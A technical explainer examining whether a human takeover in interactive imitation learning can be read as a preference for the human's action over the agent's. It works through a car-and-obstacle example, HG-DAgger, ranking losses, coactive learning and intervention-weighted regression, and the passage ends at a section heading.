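# Reading a takeover as a preference for the human's action over the agent's

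## What a takeover records and how a system can learn from it

In interactive imitation learning, a person supervises a machine while it practises and takes over the controls when its behaviour looks wrong. The machine, called the agent, may be a car, a robot arm or a vehicle in a video game. A takeover, which many papers call an intervention, is a stretch of time in which the supervisor controls the agent. Takeovers keep practice safe, and they leave a record of what a person did when the agent was in trouble, or seemed to be. Researchers train the agent on this record so that it needs fewer takeovers in future. In most such systems, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes, the supervisor alone still watches the agent, chooses when to step in and produces the correction.

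The record can include both what the person did and what the agent would have done at the same moment. One family of methods treats this pair as a preference. These methods assume the person's action was better and train the agent towards it and away from its own. This takes little labelling effort, because every second of a takeover yields labelled comparisons without anyone having to enter a rating. However, the person's action is not always better.

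### A car with an obstacle ahead

A car is driving on a wide road with an obstacle in the middle. Passing on the left or the right is equally safe, but going straight ends in a crash. The state, s, consists of the car's position, speed and heading and the obstacle's position at one instant. An action, a, is the next control input, which here is to steer left, steer right or hold straight. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action (or a probability for each action) in every state.

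The action value, Q(s, a), measures how good it is to take action a in state s and then continue in a specified way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, it is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The same action in the same state can have a high or low value, depending on what the agent does afterwards. For a car forty metres from an obstacle, holding straight for another tenth of a second is harmless if the car then swerves and disastrous if it never does.

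### One takeover, step by step

Now put an agent at the wheel and a supervisor beside it. At every step the policy reads the state and proposes an action, and while the supervisor is content the car carries the proposal out. At 25 metres the car is still heading for the obstacle, so the supervisor takes control and steers right. From then on the person's actions move the car and the agent's proposals move nothing. Once the car is safely on course the supervisor lets go, and the agent drives again. The log of this invented episode might read:

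| Distance to obstacle | In control | Agent's proposal | Human action | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | agent | straight | none | straight |
| 30 m | agent | straight | none | straight |
| 25 m | person | straight | right | right |
| 20 m | person | left | right | right |
| 15 m | person | right | right | right |
| 10 m | agent | right | none | right |

The way people take over varies between systems. In the road tests in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a driver turned the steering wheel to take over and pressed a button to hand back control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), operators watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser. They held down a button on a smartphone to intervene, moved the phone to steer the arm, and released the button to return control. The study's recordings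 include a yes-or-no label for whether the human was intervening.

At 25 metres the agent proposed going straight, but the car did not do so. That proposal is the displaced action, a_n (n for novice). Together with the state and the human action, a_h, it makes a takeover pair, (s, a_h, a_n). Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, log steps in two buffers. One holds steps under the agent's control as (s, a_n, s'), where s' is the next state. The other holds steps during a takeover as (s, a_n, a_h, s'), where s' is the state that the human action produced. Nobody knows where the displaced action would have led, because the car never tried it.

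A log may lack a_n, since a system can stop computing proposals while a person drives. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, keep the policy running during the takeover, in what they call shadow mode. Their robot arm acts 20 times a second. Every half second the policy predicts the next 30 actions, a second and a half of motion, and the operator sees the prediction through a headset as a path drawn in the workspace. They pair each prediction from the takeover with the motion the arm actually performed over the same second and a half, and treat the performed motion as the better of the two. They leave out the prediction on display when the operator lets go, because letting go implies that the operator accepted it.

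### The baseline: copy the person, drop the rest

The simplest way to learn from recorded human control is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, for instance by minimising the squared distance between its action and the person's. When the policy acts alone, its small errors lead it into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLIF* that the policy's shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

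DAgger, an older algorithm, reduces that growth to linear. It lets the agent act, then asks the expert for the right action in each state the agent reached. This is tedious for people. Mandlekar and colleagues count 600 labels for a single 30-second robot trajectory at 20 steps a second. Some versions of DAgger instead switch control between the person and the agent at random during the run. Kelly and colleagues argue that people then feel a lag in the controls and change how they steer.

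Their alternative is human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger. The person decides when to take control and keeps it without interruption until handing it back. Write g(s) = 1 when the person has control and g(s) = 0 when the agent has it. The action that reaches the car is

a = g(s) · a_h + (1 − g(s)) · a_n

and the training set grows only by the records (s, a_h) for which g(s) = 1. After each round of driving, the policy trains again by behavioural cloning on everything gathered so far, including an initial batch of ordinary demonstrations. From the log above, HG-DAgger would keep three facts: right at 25 metres, right at 20 and right at 15. (In the original formulation the policy sees only its own sensor readings while the person may see more, so the two can disagree for reasons that no amount of copying will fix.)

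The first test, by Kelly and colleagues, was similar to the obstacle example. The agent had to weave between stationary cars on a one-way, two-lane road, with a car roughly every 30 metres in a random lane. Every policy started from 10,000 cloned steps, and each method then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. On a real car facing simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy neither collided nor left the road. Plain cloning had one collision and six road departures, and DAgger had one of each. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are very small, though the learning curves in simulation also favour HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger depends on a supervisor who can spot danger and react quickly.

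HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did, and later work objects to this on two grounds. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show that a policy can learn to copy the recoveries almost perfectly without learning to avoid the situations that require them. Their one-tenth-scale car, trained with HG-DAgger, learned to take a corner without hitting anything, but it weaved jerkily, which they attribute to training data made up largely of jerky corrections. Mandlekar and colleagues object that, without the agent's own samples to stabilize training, the retrained policy can behave so differently from its predecessor that it makes a new set of mistakes.

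### Four uses of the same log

A system can learn from a takeover by imitating the human's action, giving that action extra weight, ranking it above the agent's action that it replaced, or penalising the agent's step that led to the takeover.

Intervention-weighted regression, the method of Mandlekar and colleagues, is the smallest change from HG-DAgger. It clones the agent's steps as well as the human's and raises the share of human steps in training. It would use all six rows of the log, but it would treat none of the actions as bad.

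Ranking also uses the agent's action, which imitation ignores. In the example, the human's choice to steer right is ranked above the agent's choice to go straight at 25 metres and above its choice to steer left at 20 metres. Peng and colleagues use this comparison to learn an action value, labelling the human action +1 and the displaced agent action −1. They explicitly assume that the human always demonstrates desired actions. Jiang and colleagues train the policy itself with a pairwise preference loss, which falls as the policy makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one.

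A system can penalise the agent's last step before a takeover without knowing which action the person overrode or assuming that the person drives well. Luo and colleagues give that step a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0, then train the agent on these rewards with reinforcement learning. Here the penalty would fall on holding straight at 30 metres. They chose this approach because people find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed a real problem but has not demonstrated good driving. The method instead assumes that people are more likely to step in when the agent is doing badly.

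Expert intervention learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, also learns from the steps where the supervisor did not take over. It treats these steps as good enough, except for the last few before a takeover.

### What does ranking add, and when is it false?

In the invented log, the comparison at 25 metres is sound. The agent would crash if it kept going straight, and the supervisor stepped in for that reason. By 20 metres the agent has changed its proposal to left. If there is still room on both sides, left is also safe, but the pair ranks right above left, and training gives it the same weight as the earlier pair. The supervisor never rejected left. They were already steering right and may not have known what the agent was proposing. A policy trained on this pair learns to avoid a safe action.

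Plain imitation also has trouble with an obstacle that can be passed on either side. If half the demonstrations steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1), the single action with the smallest squared error is 0, straight ahead. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) gives the example of a tree, where a policy that can represent only one course averages the two and drives into the trunk. The same ambiguity can distort measurements of how well a policy drives. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a system on human steering to drive a small off-road truck. Its choice among left, straight and right differed from the driver's on 35.8% of test frames, although it would have hit very few obstacles. They attribute this partly to the error measure, which accepts only the driver's choice even when turning either way around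 an obstacle may be valid.

Ranking the two actions requires a stronger assumption than imitation, though. Cloning the human's "right" lowers the probability of every other action by default, whereas ranking it above the agent's "left" specifically lowers the probability of "left". This helps if "left" was a real mistake but does harm otherwise. What does a system gain from ranking the two actions beyond what it gets by copying the human's, and how often is the ranking wrong?

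Jiang and colleagues offer an unusually clean comparison of ranking with HG-DAgger-style cloning because they trained both on the same recordings. They recorded five episodes of corrections for each of four robot tasks and ran 25 tests per result. Ranking raised success over cloning from 40% to 68% on folding a towel and from 28% to 52% on a task with a pot and a carrot. On putting a lemon in a drawer, success rose from 36% to 40%, which is one extra success in 25, and on picking up a banana both methods scored 56%.

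Those corrections all came from operators who could preview the robot's planned motion and step in early. When the researchers mixed in episodes from operators without the preview, keeping the total at five, cloning improved on every task and ranking collapsed, to 20% on the towel and zero on the carrot. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but a drop of that size on all four tasks is hard to attribute to chance in the test runs. Ranking evidently depends more on the quality of its data than cloning does.

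*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rate directly. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, producing about 200,000 logged steps. The study then scored the human's and the robot's actions with a reference action value trained separately on task success. The human action scored higher in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. The reference is itself a learned estimate and may undervalue ways of doing the task that its own policy seldom tried, so some of these apparent errors may not be errors. Still, a method that assumes the human action is better in every pair would train on many doubtful labels. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch between the people and the robot's final policy to different valid solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

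## What the label "human better, agent worse" asserts

Before anyone can count how often the human's action in a takeover pair was better, "better" needs a definition. The usual one compares action values:

Q(s, a_h) > Q(s, a_n)

Both values assume the same continuation after the action. Immediate reward would be a poor substitute for Q. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task with a reward only at the goal. Two stretches of behaviour that both fall short receive zero reward, even if one moved towards the goal and the other away. Steering right 25 metres before an obstacle also receives no immediate reward, because its benefit comes later.

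### From an inequality to a probability

People make mistakes, and a strict inequality leaves no room for them. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952 and turns the gap between two values into a probability:

P(a_h preferred to a_n in s) = σ(β [Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_n)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the sigmoid, and the positive number β sets how reliably people pick the better option. With β = 1, a gap in value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. A system learns from comparisons by finding the values that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. In an ordinary comparison study, the person could have picked either item, but in a takeover log, a rule marks the human's action as preferred every time. The model therefore allows for errors in a choice that the person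 may never have made.

The value of the state itself drops out of the comparison. Write V(s) for the value of being in state s, before choosing an action, and A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) for the advantage of an action, meaning how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual behaviour there. Both actions in a takeover pair share the state, so

Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_n) = [V(s) + A(s, a_h)] − [V(s) + A(s, a_n)] = A(s, a_h) − A(s, a_n)

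This cancellation is a strength of the pair. People tend to take over in bad situations, where every action has a low value, and a method that compared human steps from those situations with agent steps from easy ones would mistake a hard state for a bad action. However, the cancellation also means that the pair holds no information about how bad the situation was. Adding 100 to the value of every action at 25 metres would leave the probability unchanged. The pair also doesn't show which earlier steps led to the situation. Holding straight at 30 metres, the step that Luo and colleagues penalise, appears in no takeover pair.

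### From values to the policy's own probabilities

A policy outputs probabilities of actions, not values. Hejna and colleagues link the two in a method that trains a policy from human comparisons of short segments of behaviour, without first learning a reward or value function. In their model, the probability that a person prefers one segment to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the segments' summed advantages, with later steps counting for less. These advantages, written A*, are taken under the best possible policy and measure how much worse each action is than ideal behaviour.

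The link comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant in which the agent earns a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its choices random. If the values include this bonus, the best policy π* has a simple form:

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α), and therefore A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

A takeover pair is the shortest case their model allows, with two segments of one step each that start in the same state. Substituting the second equation into the difference of advantages gives

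Q*(s, a_h) − Q*(s, a_n) = α [log π*(a_h | s) − log π*(a_n | s)]

With β = 1, the probability of the preference becomes

P(a_h preferred to a_n in s) = σ(α log [π*(a_h | s) / π*(a_n | s)])

The expression no longer contains a value function, so a system can put the policy it is training in place of π* and adjust that policy until the recorded preferences become probable. Losses that train a policy directly on takeover pairs start from this idea. Suppose that at 25 metres the policy gives "straight" a probability of 60% and "left" and "right" 20% each. If α is 1, the model gives the recorded preference for right over straight a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, so training will raise the probability of right relative to straight.

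The label constrains only the odds between the two actions, so a policy that gives right 2% and straight 1% fits the pair exactly as well as one that gives them 60% and 30%. Hejna and colleagues point out that a policy's probabilities must sum to one, so a constant can't be added to every value in a state. With a limited set of comparisons, however, many policies still fit equally well, including some that give high probability to actions nobody recorded.

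They also prove that, with unlimited data, their method recovers the best policy for the person's goals. The proof assumes that the preferences came from the model above. For takeover pairs, this means assuming three things that a takeover log doesn't guarantee: that the person compared these two actions, judged them as single actions rather than as the beginnings of longer manoeuvres, and had a definite continuation in mind.

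### Thirty-nine proposals that nobody saw

A takeover that lasts 40 steps would be four seconds of human driving in the experiments in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), where ten steps last one second. If the policy keeps running in the background, the log gains 40 human actions and the 40 agent actions they displaced, and the pairwise reading turns them into 40 preferences.

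The person, however, took control because of something they had seen the car do or expected it to do. Unless the system displayed the agent's 39 later displaced actions, nobody saw or judged them. The car never carried out the action the agent proposed at the moment of takeover either, so the person could have rejected it only if they foresaw it, for example by thinking "it is going to keep going straight".

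Some descriptions of the data overlook this. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) forms a "zero-cost preference pair" at each intervention state and describes the policy's action in the pair as the one that triggered the intervention. That description can fit at most one step in a long takeover, so it is usually wrong for the large majority of steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues logged about 40,000 takeover steps across roughly 2,000 episodes. Even if every episode had contained three takeovers, 85% of those steps would have come after the first step of a takeover.

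Their data also cast doubt on whether the first action the person replaced had much to do with the decision to step in. They compared the value of the robot's proposed action with the value of the best action in the same state, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. Takeovers instead followed several steps in which the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall.

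In data set aside for testing, a rule that predicted interventions from recent progress caught 61% of intervention steps, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of the robot's current action caught 45%, and 11% of its alarms were correct. Random guessing at the true intervention rate scored about 8% on both measures. The current action therefore carries some information about why people step in, but recent progress carries more, and neither rule comes close to explaining the decision.

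Whether people take over also depends on the agent's reputation. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for some participants and only 25% for others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the less competent robot and were more prone to correct the more competent one needlessly, the reverse of what the researchers expected. The same motion can evidently lead to a takeover with one robot and not with another, which is hard to explain if people are simply comparing two actions.

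### What could still justify the labels

A label can be true even if nobody judged it, so long as there is some other reason to believe it.

The most direct remedy is to show the operator the proposals, as Jiang and colleagues do. If the operator then keeps control, that is evidence against the proposal shown, although they may also keep control just to finish a movement they have started.

Without a display, one can argue that the agent's proposals tend to persist. A policy that proposes going straight at 25 metres will often propose it again at 24, and Cai and colleagues build on the expectation that an agent repeats similar mistakes in the steps after an error. The rejection that began the takeover would then cover later proposals of the same kind. Anyone with the log can check this by comparing the later proposals with what the agent was doing just before the takeover. In the invented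 log from the previous section, they no longer match at 20 metres, where the agent had switched from straight to left.

A related safeguard is to make the penalty depend on how much the two actions differ. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), Li, Peng and Zhou penalise the agent less for an intervention when its action points the same way as the human's. This handles the pair at 15 metres, where both chose to go right and the label would rank an action above itself. It doesn't help with the pair at 20 metres, where left and right are both safe but the agent still gets the full penalty because they are opposite directions.

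Another defence relies on the person's skill. If the human's action is the best one available, then Q(s, a_h) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a, whether or not anyone saw it proposed. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert always knows the optimal correction and carries it out accurately. That is a strong assumption over 40 consecutive steps. It also gives the displaced action no special standing as evidence, since any other action could equally be labelled worse. The practical reason to use the displaced action is that the policy currently favours it, so training against it will change behaviour.

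Peng and colleagues offer a justification for the low label that doesn't depend on human judgement. Learned value functions tend to overrate actions that are missing from the data, because no recorded outcomes correct the estimates. Conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, counters this by lowering the values of such actions relative to the recorded ones. Peng and colleagues show that their training loss contains the same kind of term, 2[Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)], which shrinks as the displaced action's value falls below the human's. On this account, the low label is a precaution against an untested action, which would be a fair reason to mark down "left" at 20 metres for a while. But conservative Q-learning also uses task rewards, which can raise a good action's value again, and Peng and colleagues' method has none.

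Finally, the labels might be right often enough for the errors not to matter. There is a theory of how often is enough.

### Coactive learning: an improvement need not be the best

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies systems such as search engines, whose users improve on a result without producing the ideal one. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks B and D. The user would presumably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though some other ranking may be better still. The user supplies one of the two items being compared, as the human does in a takeover, whereas in an ordinary comparison the system supplies both.

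In round t the system sees a context x_t and presents an object y_t. The user returns an object ȳ_t. The user's satisfaction is U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numerical features and w* is a list of weights that the system does not know. The system keeps its own estimate w_t, always presents the object that scores highest under it, and after each round makes a simple correction:

w_(t+1) = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

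The weights move towards the features of the user's object and away from those of the system's. (If Q is linear in the same features, a step that makes a Bradley-Terry preference more probable points in exactly this direction. Its size shrinks as the model becomes more confident.)

The theory measures feedback by how much of the possible improvement it delivers. Let y*_t be the best object in round t. The feedback satisfies

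U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − ξ_t

Here α, which is unrelated to the α in the policy equations, is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the slack ξ_t ≥ 0 covers any shortfall. The regret, REG_T, is the average amount by which the presented objects fall short of the best ones over T rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

REG_T ≤ (1 / αT) Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest possible length of φ. The proof tracks the estimate w in two ways. Because the system always presents its current favourite, the squared length of w grows by at most 4R² per round, so after T rounds w is no longer than 2R√T. Meanwhile w · w* grows in every round by exactly the improvement that the user supplied. A short vector cannot have a large product with w*, so the total improvement cannot exceed 2R√T‖w*‖. Each improvement is at least the fraction α of that round's shortfall,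 minus the slack, which limits the total shortfall too. Dividing by αT gives the bound. They also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

In a takeover, the state corresponds to the context, the agent's displaced action to the system's object, and the human's action to the user's object. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) adapts coactive learning to robots in this way and obtains the same worst-case rate.

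The proof doesn't require the user to have looked at y_t, so a label can in principle be useful even if the user never judged the agent's action, provided the human's action was actually better. Suppose α is 0.5, and in half of all rounds the agent's action was already the best while the human's was worse by 0.2. Those rounds each need a slack of 0.2, which averages to 0.1 overall, and the first term of the bound stays at 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 however long training continues. If the human's action had been equally good in those rounds, they would need no slack. The guarantee also requires y_t to be the action the system currently ranks highest. A displaced action meets this condition when the person acts, but perhaps not when the system replays the pair after many policy updates.

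Shivaswamy and Joachims checked their assumption about users with records of 16 students searching Google. Five assessors judged the ranking inferred from clicks to be better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases the two rankings were identical, and a system can easily detect and discard these cases. The results are encouraging for implicit feedback, but these users had the original ranking on the screen.

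### One action or a whole course of action

Coactive learning doesn't specify what the "object" is. In a takeover, it could be a tenth of a second of steering or the whole manoeuvre, and the choice changes what the label means.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, faced this choice with a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to its old path. Bajcsy and colleagues treat it as information about what the robot should be doing. They begin with a model of single actions, in which a push becomes exponentially more likely as the Q-value of the combined human and robot action rises, assuming that the robot behaves optimally afterwards. Computing Q for every possible objective was too slow, so they moved to whole trajectories.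 The robot bends its planned path smoothly around the push and takes the result, ξ_H, as the path the person wanted. It then compares ξ_H with its own plan, ξ_R:

θ_new = θ + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Here θ holds the weights of the robot's objective, Φ adds up features such as height above the table along a path, and α is a step size. Bajcsy and colleagues note that their update is closely related to the coactive update. They changed the unit for computational reasons, but this also changed the preference from "a little lower now" to "lower for the rest of the way". *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the idea and argues that several corrections together may be more informative than each alone.

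For single actions, the comparison depends on the continuation Q assumes. In the example of the car at 25 metres, we score a safe pass as 1 and a crash as 0. We assume that the agent would have kept going straight if left alone, but that after the person's first correction it would have completed the safe left turn it proposed at 20 metres.

| Who drives after this one step | Steer right now | Hold straight now | Gap |
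|---|---|---|---|
| A capable driver in both cases | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent in both cases | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The person after "right", the agent after "straight" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a capable driver takes the wheel afterwards, one more step straight ahead does no harm, because there is still room to swerve at 20 metres. The supervisor was presumably comparing their own driving with the agent's. That comparison is an excellent reason to take over, but it involves two different continuations, so V(s) no longer cancels. The step from values to log-probabilities requires optimal behaviour after either action, and under that condition the two actions have equal value and the sigmoid gives one half. Cai and colleagues likewise use the value of continuing with the human's policy in their theoretical analysis. The supervisor can therefore be entirely right to intervene even when the label is false, or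 barely true, in the sense the derivation requires.

Real gaps will seldom be exactly zero, because swerving later means swerving more sharply. Still, the example fits what Teegavarapu and colleagues measured. Their reference values assume near-optimal behaviour afterwards, so one poor step should lower the value only slightly, and the quality of the current action should do little to predict when people intervene. A learned value function can also easily get small gaps wrong, which may partly explain why, on some measurements, the human's action beat the robot's in not much more than half of corrections.

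Comparing longer stretches of motion brings the label closer to what the person judged. Jiang and colleagues compare stretches long enough to contain a good part of a manoeuvre. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, go further and compare the whole corrected path with the rest of the robot's original plan, using 876 corrections from 120 people. They also derived preferences from the robot's behaviour before the intervention, which the usual takeover pair leaves out. Their hypothesis was that the value of this behaviour, as the person judged it, either fell steadily or rose to a peak and then dropped. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it were good for predicting when a person would step in.

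### The options the person had

What a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make this the basis of a general account of human feedback. They model any piece of feedback as a choice c* from a set of options C. A "grounding" ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, and r scores that behaviour:

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c))), summing over every option c in C

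In a variant, each option stands for a single action and Q* takes the place of r.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the role of C, the set of options, with a robot that has to get past a rug to a goal. If a person demonstrates a path around the rug, the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal, so a system can infer that reaching the goal is good. If the person instead corrects a path that already ends at the goal, every alternative ends there too, so the system learns nothing about the goal from the correction. Often nobody observes the set of options, and they warn that a system may then assume the wrong set and draw worse conclusions about what the person wants.

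Their formula puts imitation and ranking side by side. If C contains only a_h and a_n, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry sigmoid. If C contains every possible action, it becomes

P(a_h | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a_h)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a)), summing over all actions a

For a policy of this form, the logarithm of the right-hand side is log π(a_h | s), which behavioural cloning increases. Cloning and ranking can therefore use the same model of an imperfect person and differ only in the options that person is assumed to have had.

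At the start of a takeover, a supervisor chooses between stepping in and letting the agent carry on. Jeon and colleagues analyse switching a robot off in the same way, as a comparison between the path that ends there and the path the robot was about to follow. Once in control, the supervisor chooses among all the movements that the steering wheel or joystick allows. The agent's proposed action at each step is one of those movements, but the supervisor was not shown it as the alternative. On this account, a 40-step takeover without a display contains one comparison between two courses of action and 40 steps of demonstration, whereas the pairwise reading treats it as 40 comparisons between single actions.

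## Intervention-weighted regression: more weight for the human's action, no penalty for the agent's

If a takeover is mostly demonstration, a system can learn from it without comparing the two actions at all. Intervention-weighted regression, in which Mandlekar and colleagues clone both the human's and the agent's steps but favour the human's, minimises

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where (s_I, a_I) is a random step from the takeovers and (s_R, a_R) is a random step from the rest of the data. The robot carried out both actions. The displaced action a_n appears nowhere, so the method works even if the policy stops computing proposals during a takeover.

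Half of every training batch in this method comes from outside the takeovers, but some later papers miss this. Cai and colleagues group the method with HG-DAgger as imitation of takeover data that makes no use of what the agent collected, as do Cai, Peng and Zhou in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025). A survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), correctly notes that the method keeps all the data.

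The weights determine how closely training fits each sample, and no sample counts against any action, so the weights don't express a preference between two actions. The heavier and lighter samples also usually come from different states, unlike the two actions in a takeover pair, because the person drove in some states and the agent in others.

### The human as curator of the data

Mandlekar and colleagues justify the method with an argument from reinforcement learning. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and let R(τ) be its total discounted reward, which must be positive here. Write p_π(τ) for the probability that the policy produces τ. The aim is a policy with a high expected return. Now bring in a second distribution over trajectories, q(τ). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

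log E_p[R(τ)] = log E_q[R(τ) p_π(τ) / q(τ)] ≥ E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π)

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q and p_π are identical and grows as they become more different. Raising the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected return.

In this account, q is the training data, and the person curates it by choosing when to take over. While the policy stays fixed, the person improves the data by turning failures into successes. The divergence penalizes data that strays too far from what the policy does by itself. People mostly stay close to that behavior without trying, because the agent is in control whenever they aren't.

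Then the data stay fixed and the policy trains. Training can change only the policy's action probabilities, not how the world responds, so it reduces to behavioural cloning, which maximises the average of log π(a | s) over the data. The two stages alternate, and each runs once per round of supervision.

The closeness penalty is the reason for keeping the agent's steps. HG-DAgger in effect treats q as containing only human-controlled steps, which puts q far from p_π, so the retrained policy can drift into new mistakes. Cloning the agent's steps encourages the policy to keep visiting the states where corrections exist.

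The argument doesn't, however, produce the weights. For a fixed policy, the distribution that maximises the bound is proportional to R(τ) p_π(τ), which weights whole trajectories by their return and ignores who was in control. Mandlekar and colleagues instead assume that the person's curation takes the form

q(s, a) ∝ α ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a)

where ρ_I describes the takeover samples, ρ_R describes the others, and α sets the priority of the takeovers. Rather than tune α, they set it to |D_R| / |D_I|, the ratio of the two dataset sizes, because this worked well across their datasets.

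### Nine to one

Suppose the log holds 900 agent samples and 100 human samples. Then α = 900 / 100 = 9, so each human sample counts nine times, and the human samples have a total weight of 100 × 9 = 900, the same as the agent samples. The weights balance only if the ρ terms are counts. If each summed to one, α = 9 would give the human samples 90% of the weight. In practice, the system draws batches of equal size from the two datasets.

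The rule fixes the human samples' share of the total weight at one half, so each human sample gets less extra weight as takeovers get longer. If the person drove for more than half of the recorded steps, α would fall below one and each human sample would count for less than an agent sample.

Suppose the policy cannot tell apart ten recorded states near the obstacle. In nine of them the agent held straight (0), and in one the person steered right (+1). The single action with the smallest squared error is the weighted average, which is 0.1 with equal weights and 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5 when the person's action has weight α = 9. The larger weight makes the policy steer further right, but the agent's mistakes still pull it towards the obstacle.

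### Why a takeover is supposed to mark a hard place

Mandlekar and colleagues designed the weighting for robot manipulation, where some moments matter far more than others. A robot inserting a pod into a coffee machine needs one precise sequence of movements, because a small deviation makes the pod hit the rim, whereas a driver can steer in many slightly different ways and stay on the road. Mandlekar and colleagues call regions that require this precision bottlenecks. A policy trained on demonstrations is most likely to fail there, so people tend to take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and let go once it is through. The timing of the takeover therefore indicates where the bottleneck is, and the human's actions show how to get through it.

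Intervention-weighted regression rests on a weaker assumption than the pairwise reading. The state must have been important and the human's action worth copying, but the agent's proposal at that instant need not have been worse. This fits the finding by Teegavarapu and colleagues that takeovers follow stalled progress more than a poor current action. But people also take over late or needlessly, and then the extra weight goes to the wrong samples.

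### Threading and coffee making

The original experiments used a simulated robot arm on two tasks. In threading, the arm picked up a rod and inserted it into a ring that moved easily when touched. In coffee making, it picked up a pod, inserted it into a machine and closed the lid. One operator supervised threading and three supervised coffee making.

Each operator began with 30 full demonstrations and a policy trained on them. Three rounds of supervision followed, each lasting until the new takeover samples reached about a third of the size of the initial dataset, so every method got the same amount of human driving. In a further comparison, the same effort went into collecting more full demonstrations.

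| Success rate after the final round | Threading | Coffee making |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All data, no balancing | 74.7% | not reported |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures average three training runs per dataset, using the best saved version of the policy from each run, tested over 50 attempts. Choosing the best version inflates every method's results, though not obviously one method's more than another's.

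The methods differed in their data as well as their training rule, because each operator was supervising the policy that the method had produced in the previous round. A better policy could have led to more useful takeovers. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore retrained every method on the final datasets that the other methods had gathered. For threading, the success rates were:

| Training rule | HG-DAgger's data | Unbalanced method's data | Weighted method's data |
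|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| All data, no balancing | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

Each column compares training rules on the same data. Weighting came first in every column, but its lead over the unbalanced version was 7 to 10 points on two datasets and only 1.3 points on the data collected with weighting. Results varied by several points between runs, so 1.3 points is no evidence of a difference. Across the top row, HG-DAgger gained six points when trained on the weighted method's data, so better data may explain part of the original gap. For coffee making, the training rule explains almost all of the gap. On HG-DAgger's data, weighting reached 85.6%, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger.

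The experiments support keeping the agent's steps and weighting the human's more heavily. They can't show whether ranking the human's action above the agent's would have helped further, since no method in the comparison trained against the actions the human replaced.

### Sirius: stop copying the seconds before a takeover

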